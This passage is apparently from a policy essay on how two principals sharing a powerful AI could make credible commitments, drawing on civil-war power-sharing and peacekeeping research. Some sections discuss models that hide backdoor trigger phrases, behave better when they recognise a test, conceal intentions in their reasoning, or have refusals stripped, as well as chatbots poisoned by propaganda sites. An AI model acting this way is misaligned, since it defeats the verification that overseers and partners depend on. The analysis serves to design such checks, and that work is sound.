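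Finally, R could install a switch that automatically shuts down its own assets if it strikes first, for instance by cutting the power to its military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return after a participant reported a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. D would need to know that the switch worked and that R could not disconnect it. R would worry that D might forge evidence of a strike to disable R's defences. An override would protect R from false alarms, but a dominant R could use it to escape punishment.

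R could get around any of these measures by using a restricted AI to help build an unrestricted one. Patell and Guest suggest that each AI could refuse to help build its successor unless the successor had the same restriction. That would require controlling AI behaviour through many generations, which nobody can yet do. A weaker protection is that R would have to pay for a second system while still running the first.

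### The agreed objective as the promise

A shared AI's objective is a promise about how its work will be divided in the future, because the objective determines how much the AI will do for D next year. An AI that kept dividing its work as agreed, whatever R told it, would supply the commitment that is missing in Powell's model.

In the running example, if R promises D all of this year's output and half of every later year's, R can gain half a year's output next year by breaking the deal. Any obstacle that would make R lose at least that much output is enough to hold R to the deal. An objective that R cannot rewrite is such an obstacle if R would need at least six months to train a replacement AI. D's protection comes from this delay, so it weakens as training becomes faster and disappears if R already has a spare model.

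Instead of open conflict, R could also quietly retrain the shared AI in its own favour. D can rely on the AI's objective only if D can detect such retraining.

### What D must be able to check

D first needs evidence that the agreed data and training methods produced the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could repeat selected parts of the training on a small group of chips that both sides guard. If the results match R's records, R probably trained the model as it said. R might still design code or data to fool the check, and the paper lists detecting such tricks as an unsolved problem.

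D can know how R trained the model without knowing how it will behave. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Agarwal proved that no program can decide, for every AI system able to carry out any computation, whether it will follow a given rule on all inputs. For simpler networks the question is NP-hard, so no known method can answer every case in a reasonable time. These results rule out a general certificate, but D can still test particular systems. If an AI divides its work correctly in 1,000 random tests, D can be 95% confident that it errs in fewer than about 0.3% of similar cases. But random tests would almost certainly miss a secret phrase that R had trained the model to obey, and some models behave better when they recognise a test.

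Each update gives R another opportunity to change the objective. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved model and check that the model running in the data centres matches it. They would also have to see the hidden instructions the model receives before each request, because R could use them to change its behaviour without altering the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the authenticity of evaluations as a separate goal. This matters to D because R could show the inspectors one model and use another. Genuine improvements also change the fingerprint, so D would need a say in each release.

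Copies of the AI are the hardest to control. Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking the declared uses of AI chips, accounting for all activity at known data centres, and ruling out hidden ones. Their methods are meant for activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing, so R could alter a stolen copy without being noticed. Running the copy on a large scale would take many chips, which would give inspectors another chance to detect it. D would be safer if R never held a complete copy, as under Forethought's proposal to split the encrypted model among the founders.

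Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence. Chip security features, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors such as power meters all need more research, and until that is done a determined state could probably evade them. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence could start much sooner. In a shared project, D's own engineers can also report what they see, although R's staff may do the crucial work elsewhere.

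### The danger of fixing a mistaken objective

Making it harder for R to rewrite the objective also makes it harder for anyone to correct a mistake. Many AI safety researchers consider the ability to change an AI's goals essential for preventing accidents. Patell and Guest warn that a technique for making principles permanent would work just as well for bad principles.

Suppose a permanent objective would prevent a conflict that wastes 1 of the AI's total value of 10, but the objective might contain an error that would waste 4 unless someone corrected it. Making the objective permanent is then worthwhile only if the chance of such an error is below 25%. The principals would choose the objective before seeing the AI work, so they could not safely assume that the chance was that low.

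They could reduce this danger by allowing amendments that both approve. They could then correct errors that harm both sides, such as a misunderstanding that led the AI to waste its work, but not an error that favoured R, since R would refuse to correct it. Each principal could also have the right to pause the AI but not to rewrite it. A pause would limit the damage while they negotiated, though D could threaten one just to get better terms.

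Fixing the objective for a limited time may be enough. In the running example, D can get 5.5 by fighting now. If the AI kept D's share at 0.6 for 11 years and R then cut it to 0.45, peace would be worth slightly more than 5.5 to D. If R also gave D all of the first year's output, five years of protection would be enough. D would not attack when the protection ended, because its chance of winning would have fallen long before. R would gain about 0.5 by breaking the five-year arrangement in its second year, so the lock would need to be about as strong as a permanent one while it lasted.

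The principals need to settle such terms early. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates sharply. They also list value lock-in among the challenges that such progress would bring. A short initial term with a fixed minimum for D would address both concerns better than a detailed objective meant to be permanent.

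### AI that follows a treaty

The principals could write a treaty and require their AI to obey it, instead of turning the whole bargain into an objective. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose agents that follow a state's instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. They aim partly to reassure states behind in AI, which fear that the leader will withdraw its promise to share the benefits once its lead has grown.

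*Law-Following AI 3* explains that a state or company can act only through its agents, so its promises are worth little unless it can show that its agents will keep them. Human officials sometimes refuse an illegal order or report it to the press. An AI that was loyal to R and indifferent to the treaty would do neither. It might also break the treaty on its own initiative whenever that helped R, and D could not tell whether R had ordered the breach.

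In Maas and Olasunkanmi's simplest design, the AI reasons in writing before it acts. It looks for ways a planned action might breach the treaty and considers how the relevant clause could apply. If the text is unclear, it consults other legal sources or the rulings of a tribunal the treaty has set up. It then estimates the risk of a breach and refuses to act if the risk is above an agreed limit.

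AI's lack of legal skill is becoming a smaller obstacle. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, and its o3 model earned several A+ grades in 2025, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. In a 2025 international moot court competition, judges gave AI-written arguments average to superior scores but found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation.

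It is much less certain that the written reasoning reflects how the AI reached its decision. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in the assumption that an AI can reflect on the law and decide to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge much of this problem. In experiments by Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models described the correct method for identifying a rule of international law but had not used it to reach their answers. Training that penalises a model for writing down bad intentions can teach it to hide them. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that states could test the agents until they were satisfied with the decisions, much as people assess a judge by the consistency of the rulings. That is reasonable for routine cases, but nobody can test in advance how the AI would respond to an order from a dominant R, which is the case that matters most to D.

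R could also influence the sources that the AI consults. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a network of pro-Russian websites that published as many as 10,000 articles a day, apparently to affect what chatbots learn. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories at least a third of the time. A similar campaign could plant false evidence about how states had applied a treaty. The principals could guard against this by letting the AI consult only an authenticated set of documents.

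Even honest agents may disagree about what the treaty requires. R and D would each probably want their own AI to choose the most favourable interpretation it could defend. A team of agents could break the treaty together while each judged its own small task to be legal. Participants at a workshop reported by O'Keefe and colleagues also objected that automatic obedience can make a rule much harsher than its drafters intended. People write many rules expecting officials to enforce them selectively.

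Maas and Olasunkanmi think present agents are too unreliable for their scheme. The principals of a shared AI could make such a scheme easier to carry out by choosing clauses that need little interpretation. An AI can apply "half of all working time" more consistently than "a fair regard for both parties", and D would notice a missed delivery quickly. A ban on using the AI for secret research would be much harder for D to monitor.

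### When commitments become threats

A treaty-following AI is one way to use AI to make commitments. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes four other ways agents can commit themselves: reputation, a trusted central authority, contracts, and hardware. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which cites Fearon and Powell on the harm caused by being unable to commit, suggests connecting AI agents to existing tools such as escrow and assurance contracts. Under an assurance contract, each party has to contribute only if enough others do.

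The ability to bind itself can also help a party make threats. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel, which forces the other to swerve. If both drivers do this, they crash. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI commitments could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and prevent people from stepping in when the stakes are high.

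Suppose D programmed an AI to destroy the shared system unless D received 0.7 of the output, while R programmed another to refuse any demand above 0.5. Each principal might expect the other to give way, and if both were wrong, neither could stop the destruction. R also worries that once its partners know it can bind itself, they may demand promises that go far beyond leaving D's share alone. A rule that the shared AI accepts binding instructions only from both principals together would keep one-sided threats out of that system, but each principal could still make them with an AI of its own.

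## Outside guarantees and power-sharing after civil wars

If D does not trust R's promises, it can ask an outsider to enforce the deal, or keep enough power to enforce the deal itself. Civil wars offer the longest record of both methods, with mixed results. Caplan (2017), in *Why Peace Endures*, counts 105 countries that had a civil war between 1945 and 2013, 59 of which later fell back into violent conflict. A government and a rebel group that make peace usually have to combine their forces in a single state, much as principals might merge separate AI programmes into one.

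### Disarming as a power shift

In most of the earlier examples, the balance between R and D shifted because R's economy or technology grew, but in a civil war the peace agreement itself shifts the balance. Once rebels hand in their weapons and leave their territory, they can no longer make the government keep the terms it promised in return.

The political scientist Barbara Walter thinks the commitment problem explains why so few civil wars end in a settlement. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), she reports that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, compared with 20% of civil wars. Rebels who have disarmed may not survive the first attack if the government breaks the agreement, whereas states that make peace keep their armies and withdraw behind their borders, so each is little worse off than before if the other cheats.

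Suppose D is a rebel group with a 40% chance of winning now and a 5% chance after it disarms. With the discount factor and costs of the running example, D will reject every peaceful division if its chance of winning falls by more than 17 percentage points in one year. Disarming lowers it by 35 points, so D keeps fighting no matter what the government offers.

Disarming in stages may not help. Walter argues that every such plan eventually leaves a group unable to defend itself, and its opponent only has to wait for that moment. Spacing out the AI's improvements helped R and D because D could keep what it received at each step. Ministries and land are worse compensation, since the government can take them back once the rebels are weak.

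Walter also argues that even a plan that is 95% safe may be too risky to accept. Average payoffs don't justify so strict a limit. If peace gives the rebels 40% of a stake worth 10, and fighting gives them 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, they should accept up to a 12.5% risk of losing everything. A 5% risk would stop them only if the deal were barely better than war, or if they cared far more about survival than about their average payoff, both of which are plausible after years of killing.

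### Walter's evidence on guarantees

Walter studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. The two sides held serious talks in 17 of them, and 8 of the 17 ended in a settlement that lasted at least five years. Walter defined a security guarantee as any explicit or implicit promise by an outside power to protect the sides while they carried out the treaty. It could be as weak as a public promise to intervene or as strong as 10,000 deployed soldiers.

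All six talks with a guarantee succeeded, compared with two of the eleven without one. If guarantees made no difference, the chance that all six would be among the eight successes would be about 1 in 440. The two unguaranteed successes were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. In both countries, peasant bands or hired tribes had done most of the fighting, so neither side had to disband a loyal army.

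Other factors explained success much less well, although a military stalemate did help. Ethnic divisions, skilled mediation and an easily divided stake had little or no connection with success. The sides in long and deadly wars were more likely to negotiate, but no more likely to reach a lasting settlement once they did.

Security was often the last issue the sides settled. In Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the rebel leader Robert Mugabe said he would rather let his opponent hold every seat in parliament than win a majority while his opponent kept the army. The rebels signed in 1979 only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them there until a new government took office. In Uganda, a 1985 accord divided the leadership of a new army between the two sides, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force, and the accord was never carried out.

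Walter's *Committing to Peace* (2002) extended the study to wars that began by 1992 and treated negotiating, signing an agreement and carrying it out as separate decisions. The sides signed an agreement in 62% of negotiations, but almost half of those agreements were never carried out. An outside guarantee and a promised share of power best predicted whether the sides would sign an agreement and carry it out.

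Guarantees have a perfect record in the 1997 study partly because of how Walter counted cases. Walter treated a case as having no guarantee if the promised force never arrived, as in Chad in 1979. Walter also counted very large foreign armies as guarantees if they brought peace, so their success is partly a matter of definition. The study counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success, although most historians date the end of the civil war there to 1990. The study is therefore stronger evidence that talks without guarantees usually fail than that talks with them almost always succeed.

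### Peacekeepers and harder cases

Outsiders choose where to help. Simply comparing deals with and without guarantees will therefore exaggerate the outsiders' effect if they guarantee only deals that would have lasted anyway, and hide it if they go to the most dangerous places.

Suppose there are 50 easy cases, in which war returns 20% of the time, and 50 hard ones, in which it returns 60% of the time. Peacekeepers go to 10 easy cases and 40 hard ones, and halve the risk in each. War then returns in 26% of the cases with peacekeepers and 28% of those without, so the missions seem to have almost no effect even though they halve the risk.

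To deal with this problem, Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, first examined where peacekeepers go, using 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars. They went to 78% of the wars that ended in an informal truce and over 60% of those that ended in a treaty, but only 11% of those that one side won. Since peace usually lasts longer after a victory, peacekeepers mostly went where peace was harder to keep.

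Fortna then estimated the risk of renewed war, adjusting for how the war had ended, its length and death toll, the country's level of development, and several other conditions. The table gives the estimated fall in that risk associated with peacekeeping in the years after the Cold War. In the first column, peacekeepers get credit only for peace that holds while they are present. The second also includes peace that holds after they leave.

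| Type of mission | Fall in risk while present | Fall in risk, including after departure |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 68% | 84% |
| Observers | 81% | 94% |
| Traditional peacekeeping | 86% | 83% |
| Multidimensional (also helps with tasks such as elections) | 53% | 84% |
| Enforcement without full consent | 43% | 73% |

The figures for separate types are rough because the analysis covers only 51 cases, and Fortna could adjust only for difficulties measured in the data. Over the whole period since 1947, the risk was about a third lower while peacekeepers were present, but this difference could have been due to chance. Columbia Magazine reports that Fortna's later book, which covered 60 civil wars, found that peacekeepers cut the chance of renewed fighting within five years by 50% to 80%.

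Walter concluded that only missions backed by a promise to use force help to end a war, but Fortna found that observers do at least as well as missions with a mandate to fight. Their results differ partly because Walter asks whether the sides reach a settlement, while Fortna asks whether a pause in fighting lasts. Enforcement missions may also be sent to the hardest cases. Even so, observers who could not stop an attack can reassure each side that the other is not preparing one. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016), in *United Nations peacekeeping dynamics and duration post civil conflict peace*, argue that the number and type of personnel matter as well as the presence of a mission.

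Fortna finds that states with large armies seldom receive peacekeepers. Countries such as India and Nigeria have resisted them in their own civil wars while sending troops to peacekeeping missions elsewhere. A strong R could refuse a guarantor in the same way, so D needs to obtain one before R becomes strong.

### Four kinds of power-sharing

Rebels can also ask for a share of power that will outlast the peacekeepers. *Managing Conflict after Civil War* (Hoddie 2014) describes four kinds. Political power-sharing reserves offices or seats for each side, as in Bosnia's three-person presidency. Territorial power-sharing lets a group govern its own region. Military power-sharing usually brings rebels into the national army, though after 1995 the Bosnian Serbs kept separate forces. Economic power-sharing divides money or resources, as when the Philippine government promised a new autonomous region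 a share of the income from its natural resources in 2014.

Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, examined 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. Peace was more likely to last when the agreement included more of the four kinds of power-sharing. One reason is that if the sides fail to carry out one part, the others still offer some protection. Such failures are common. Hoddie and Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, studied 16 agreements to share military power and found that the sides fully carried out those terms in only half of them. Peace was more likely to last where they did, although sides that already expected peace would also have been readier to merge their armies.

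Michaela Mattes and Burcu Savun sorted the terms of peace agreements by how they work. Some terms, such as a guaranteed place in government, reduce a side's fear of what its opponent will do with power. Others, such as separating the two armies, make a return to war more costly. Both kinds helped peace last in the agreements Mattes and Savun studied. For a shared AI, a veto would be a term of the first kind, and chips that R kept in escrow abroad would be a term of the second.

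A summary of Glassmyer and Sambanis (2008), *Rebel—Military Integration and Civil War Termination*, by the research service GSDRC reports that merging the armies works more as an economic measure, by giving former fighters jobs, than as a security measure. The study begins with the rebels' fear that the government will go back on its word once they demobilise. Merging does seem to address that fear directly, because the rebels keep their weapons and gain a place inside the force that might attack them.

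Sustainable Security's *The Missing Link(s) Between Military Integration and Civil War Resumption* (2017) explains that most other statistical studies had found a benefit from merging armies because they counted agreements to merge without checking whether anyone had carried them out. Actual mergers over four decades gave little evidence that merging made peace last. A likely reason is that soldiers whom the government pays, posts and promotes are a weak check on it. D's engineers would be in a similar position if they worked in R's building under R's managers.

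Walter found that internal arrangements and outside guarantees can partly replace each other. Settlements with detailed terms needed less outside force, as four of the six guaranteed settlements show.

| Settlement | Outside guarantee | Terms between the sides |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 1972 | A personal promise by Ethiopia's emperor, Haile Selassie | A southern government with its own taxes, and a southern army command drawn equally from north and south |
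| Nicaragua, 1989 | 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers | 23 self-governing zones for the rebels, while the governing party kept command of the army |
| Zimbabwe, 1979 | 1,200 Commonwealth troops | A fifth of the seats in the lower house for whites, and rebel assembly points near friendly borders |
| Lebanon, 1958 | 14,000 American troops | A cabinet of two Christians and two Muslims |

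Sudan's settlement lasted eleven years. Its guarantor, Haile Selassie, lost his throne in 1974, but the terms stayed in place for another nine years. They ended in 1983, when Sudan's president, determined to cancel them, abolished the southern government and war returned.

### When each side could retake the capital

Roessler and Ohls argue in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States* (2018) that power-sharing can last without outsiders or strong institutions if each side could credibly recapture the state after losing its place in government. A ruler who shares power gives a rival the chance to stage a coup, but a ruler who excludes a strong rival risks a civil war, a dilemma Roessler calls the coup–civil war trap. The ruler accepts the risk of a coup only if the rival is strong enough to make exclusion more dangerous. Once in government, the rival refrains from a coup only if the ruler's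 group could fight its way back to power. Much of their evidence comes from sub-Saharan Africa.

Suppose the ruling group holds 0.6 of a stake worth 1, its rival holds 0.4, and each would lose 0.1 in a fight. If the ruling group expels the rival, the rival retakes the capital with probability p. The ruling group can expect 0.9 − p, which is more than its current 0.6 if p is below 0.3. If the rival seizes power instead, and the ruling group retakes the capital with probability r, the rival can expect 0.9 − r, which is more than its current 0.4 if r is below 0.5. The arrangement holds only if p is at least 0.3 and r is at least 0.5. With an equal split, both probabilities would have to be at least 0.4.

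Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) make a similar point in a review of power-sharing under dictators. A ruler really shares power only if he would lose by breaking the deal. Where institutions are weak, only the challenger's own weapons can ensure this, but the challenger could also use them to overthrow the ruler. In *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Paine (2024) shows that concessions can create a commitment problem on the opposition's side, so the ruler may prefer to face a revolt now. This is the same problem of control bringing more power later, but with the roles reversed.

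*Civil War Termination* models power-sharing more bleakly, as a lottery that ends with one side in full control and the other eliminated. Roessler and Ohls' argument implies that this lottery can continue without a winner as long as neither side could hold power after seizing it.

### Angola after the 1992 election

In May 1991 Angola's government and the rebel movement UNITA agreed to disarm, form a joint army and hold an election. The United Nations sent a few hundred unarmed observers. When Angolans voted in September 1992, most of the joint army had not yet been formed, and UNITA still had much of its own army.

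President José Eduardo dos Santos won just under 50% of the vote and UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, about 40%, so the law required a second round. The presidency controlled the army, the oil money and most appointments, and the agreement promised the loser very little. Savimbi alleged fraud and withdrew UNITA's generals from the joint army. At the end of October, fighting broke out in the capital. Government forces and armed civilians there killed several of UNITA's leaders and many of its supporters, and the country returned to full-scale war.

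UNITA then demanded more protection, and in 1993, as Walter notes, it refused to start demobilising until 12,000 UN peacekeepers were in place. The 1994 agreement seemed to correct the earlier mistakes. It gave UNITA ministries and governorships, and the UN sent about 7,000 troops. But UNITA hid many of its best soldiers and kept selling diamonds to pay for weapons. War resumed in 1998 and ended only after government troops killed Savimbi in 2002.

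The first collapse fits Walter's theory well, since the guarantee was weak and the winner would take nearly everything. The second is harder to explain this way. UNITA may still have feared what would happen once it disarmed, which is a fear a guarantor can ease. Or Savimbi may never have intended to accept second place, and a guarantor can't satisfy a party that wants all the power.

### South Sudan from 2013 to 2026

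South Sudan became independent in 2011 under President Salva Kiir, with Riek Machar as vice president. The army was made up of former militias loyal to different commanders. Kiir dismissed Machar in July 2013. That December, fighting between factions of the presidential guard grew into a civil war.

An agreement in August 2015 made Machar vice president of South Sudan again and allowed each side to keep troops in the capital, Juba. He returned in April 2016 with well over a thousand soldiers, enough to alarm President Kiir but far fewer than Kiir had nearby. In July the two forces fought in the city, and Machar, whose troops were too few to protect him, fled the country. More than 10,000 UN peacekeepers were in South Sudan, but they were not there to defend one half of the government against the other.

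The September 2018 agreement shared power more widely. It created five vice presidents, reserved ministries for each party and planned a unified army of 83,000. The unity government took office in February 2020, but the first unified units did not graduate until August 2022. The leaders postponed the country's first national election from December 2024 to December 2026.

In March 2025, the government put Machar under house arrest after a militia it linked to him overran an army base. It later charged him with murder and treason and suspended him from office. In early 2026, government and opposition forces were fighting again in Jonglei state. The agreement was still formally in force, but Machar, one of its two main signatories, was on trial while the other governed.

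Two neighbours, Sudan and Uganda, had backed the 2018 agreement as guarantors. Sudan could no longer act, because its president had lost power in 2019 and it had been in its own civil war since 2023. Uganda sent troops in 2025 to support Kiir, the stronger party. The history also fits Roessler and Ohls' argument, because Kiir moved against Machar when Machar had little prospect of retaking Juba.

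### Guarantees that expire and pacts that reward violence

Critics object that outside guarantors eventually leave. Walter's own cases of Laos and Vietnam support them, since fighting resumed there after the guarantors withdrew in the 1970s. Fortna found that peace often lasted after peacekeepers left, which partly answers the objection. But missions are more likely to leave when a country seems safe, and Fortna also found signs that the effect of peacekeeping weakens over time.

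A second objection is that power-sharing rewards violence. In Sierra Leone, rebels under Foday Sankoh had terrorised civilians with rape and mutilation. The 1999 peace accord offered him the vice presidency and the chairmanship of a commission overseeing gold and diamonds. He then obstructed the accord, and the peace process made little progress until after his arrest in 2000. Other armed groups could reasonably conclude that fighting is a route to office. Hoddie also reports the complaint that reserved seats keep wartime divisions alive. Bosnia's constitution barred a Roma and a Jewish citizen from standing for certain offices because they belonged to none of the three recognised groups.

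Researchers also dispute the statistics. Toft, in *Ending Civil Wars*, finds that war returns more often after negotiated settlements than after victories. Pospieszna and Schneider (2013), in *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"*, find that power-sharing rules do not prevent renewed conflict, and that the way a war ends largely determines whether a country adopts them. Their results conflict with Hartzell and Hoddie's, partly because researchers count different things. Fearon and Laitin found only nine cases of power-sharing after civil wars since 1945, whereas Hartzell and Hoddie looked for promises of power-sharing in 38 settlements.

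Toft's finding is less useful as advice than it seems. Victories last partly because the loser can no longer fight, and a party that expects to lose has no reason to prefer that outcome. The critics have a stronger case when they say that written promises do little by themselves. For principals who share an AI, the lesson about rewards is to fix D's protections at the start, because if R gives D a larger share each time D threatens the data centre, D will learn to threaten it.

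### A guarantor for a shared AI

None of these studies is about AI, but Walter's distinction between civil wars and wars between states suggests a choice that principals face when they sign. If D moves all its chips, engineers and models into the joint project, it is like a rebel group that has disarmed. If it keeps a working AI programme of its own, it is more like a state that keeps its army, and it needs less help from outsiders.

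Walter sets three conditions for a credible guarantor. It must have its own interest in upholding the deal, be willing and strong enough to punish either side, and show its resolve in advance. A shared AI makes the second condition much harder to meet, because the guarantor must still be strong enough to punish either side after power has shifted.

Suppose R could gain 4 by taking D's share. If the guarantor acts, R gains nothing and loses 6. R will keep the deal if the chance that the guarantor acts is at least 40%. If the AI's growth doubles R's gain to 8 and halves the guarantor's punishment to 3, that chance must be at least about 73%. If the guarantor can no longer stop or hurt R, its willingness to try won't affect R's choice.

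A guarantor's power lasts longer if it only has to withhold something R needs, rather than defeat R by force. It could hold one part of the key that decrypts the model, or supply the chips for each new training run, so that R would repeatedly need its cooperation. This protection ends if R obtains a complete copy of the model or learns to make its own chips.

The guarantor should also be hard to bribe. D and R could give it a small share of the AI's output for as long as both kept the deal. R might offer it a larger share for ignoring a breach, but the guarantor would have the same reason as D to doubt that R would keep its promise once it was dominant. Only a large payment in advance would tempt the guarantor. A guarantor that slightly favoured D could also be acceptable. Walter found that white Rhodesians, a small minority, probably felt safer because they thought Britain favoured them.

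The guarantor could show its resolve by stationing its own staff in the control rooms, so that R could not lock out D's engineers without locking out the guarantor's staff too. Wall and Cortright, two peace researchers, stress that outside forces must be ready to deploy promptly when the sides sign and must stay for the whole transition. Peacekeepers may have weeks to respond to a crisis, but R could revoke D's access in minutes, so the guarantor would need authority to act without first calling a meeting. It is also unclear when the transition would end, since each new version of the AI could shift power again.

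Two companies might already have a suitable guarantor in their own government. States would probably need a group of other states, and Walter warns that a multilateral guarantee is harder to make credible because any member's hesitation weakens it. This would be less of a problem if each member controlled something R needed, since one determined member could then act alone.

### Shares in the army and shares in the system

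The kinds of power-sharing also have counterparts in a shared AI, each of which protects D only under certain conditions.

| After a civil war | In a shared AI | D is protected as long as |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved offices and vetoes | A veto over new versions and changes to the objective | R cannot run an altered copy elsewhere |
| Mixed units in one army | Joint custody of the model, with D's staff at the controls | The system cannot run without D's staff or part of the key |
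| A separate army | Chips, engineers and a working model of D's own | D's system stays close enough to R's |
| A self-governing region | A data centre under D's laws | R still needs that data centre |
| A share of oil or mineral income | A fixed share of the AI's output | Someone can make R deliver it |

The evidence on merged armies suggests that joint custody gives D little protection if R can run the system after D's staff withdraw. Independent capacity is the most reliable item in the table because D can use it without anyone's permission. Walter found that letting each side keep weapons visible to the other made both feel safer, while demands for disarmament increased their fear. D's own AI programme could reassure both sides in the same way if R's inspectors could see how large it was.

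Hoddie also describes an alternative called power-dividing, which limits what the government may do and subjects it to checks. No country has yet adopted it after a civil war. Principals could try something similar by giving the shared AI only a few tasks, such as medical research, and keeping weapons design and the training of its successors out of the project. D would then lose less if R took control, but both would also gain less from the project.

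### Where the likeness fails

The principals have some advantages over the parties to a civil war. They have usually not spent years at war with each other, and they can divide a model more easily than a country. Walter found that governments hardly ever accepted partition, even though it would have let both sides keep their armies. If a shared AI project breaks up, each principal can leave with a complete copy of the model. D then has an independent system immediately, provided it has enough chips to run it. However, each principal loses any control over what the other does with its copy.

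Rivals in Colombia and Yemen could make peace without a guarantor because the armed men worked for whoever paid them. This suggests another way to address the commitment problem. Principals who rented all their computing from a neutral company would likewise have no data centres of their own to surrender. But the company would then hold the power that each principal had refused to give the other, so they would need a way to restrain it.

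Other differences make D's position worse. Unlike a government that turns on its former enemies, R would not depend on soldiers who might refuse. Defeated rebels can retreat to the countryside and rebuild with cheap rifles, but D could not rebuild a leading AI without scarce chips and a lot of electricity.

The most serious difference is that R may outgrow every possible guarantor. Walter's guarantors were stronger than the parties they protected when they took on the task, and no rebel group or government was about to overtake Britain or the United States. If a shared AI gave R a decisive strategic advantage, no outsider or coalition of outsiders could restrain R. Peacekeepers stay until a new national army can take over, but a guarantor of a shared AI would have to finish its work before R became stronger than the guarantor, by making sure D had its own chips, a working copy of the model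 and a part of the key that R could not replace.
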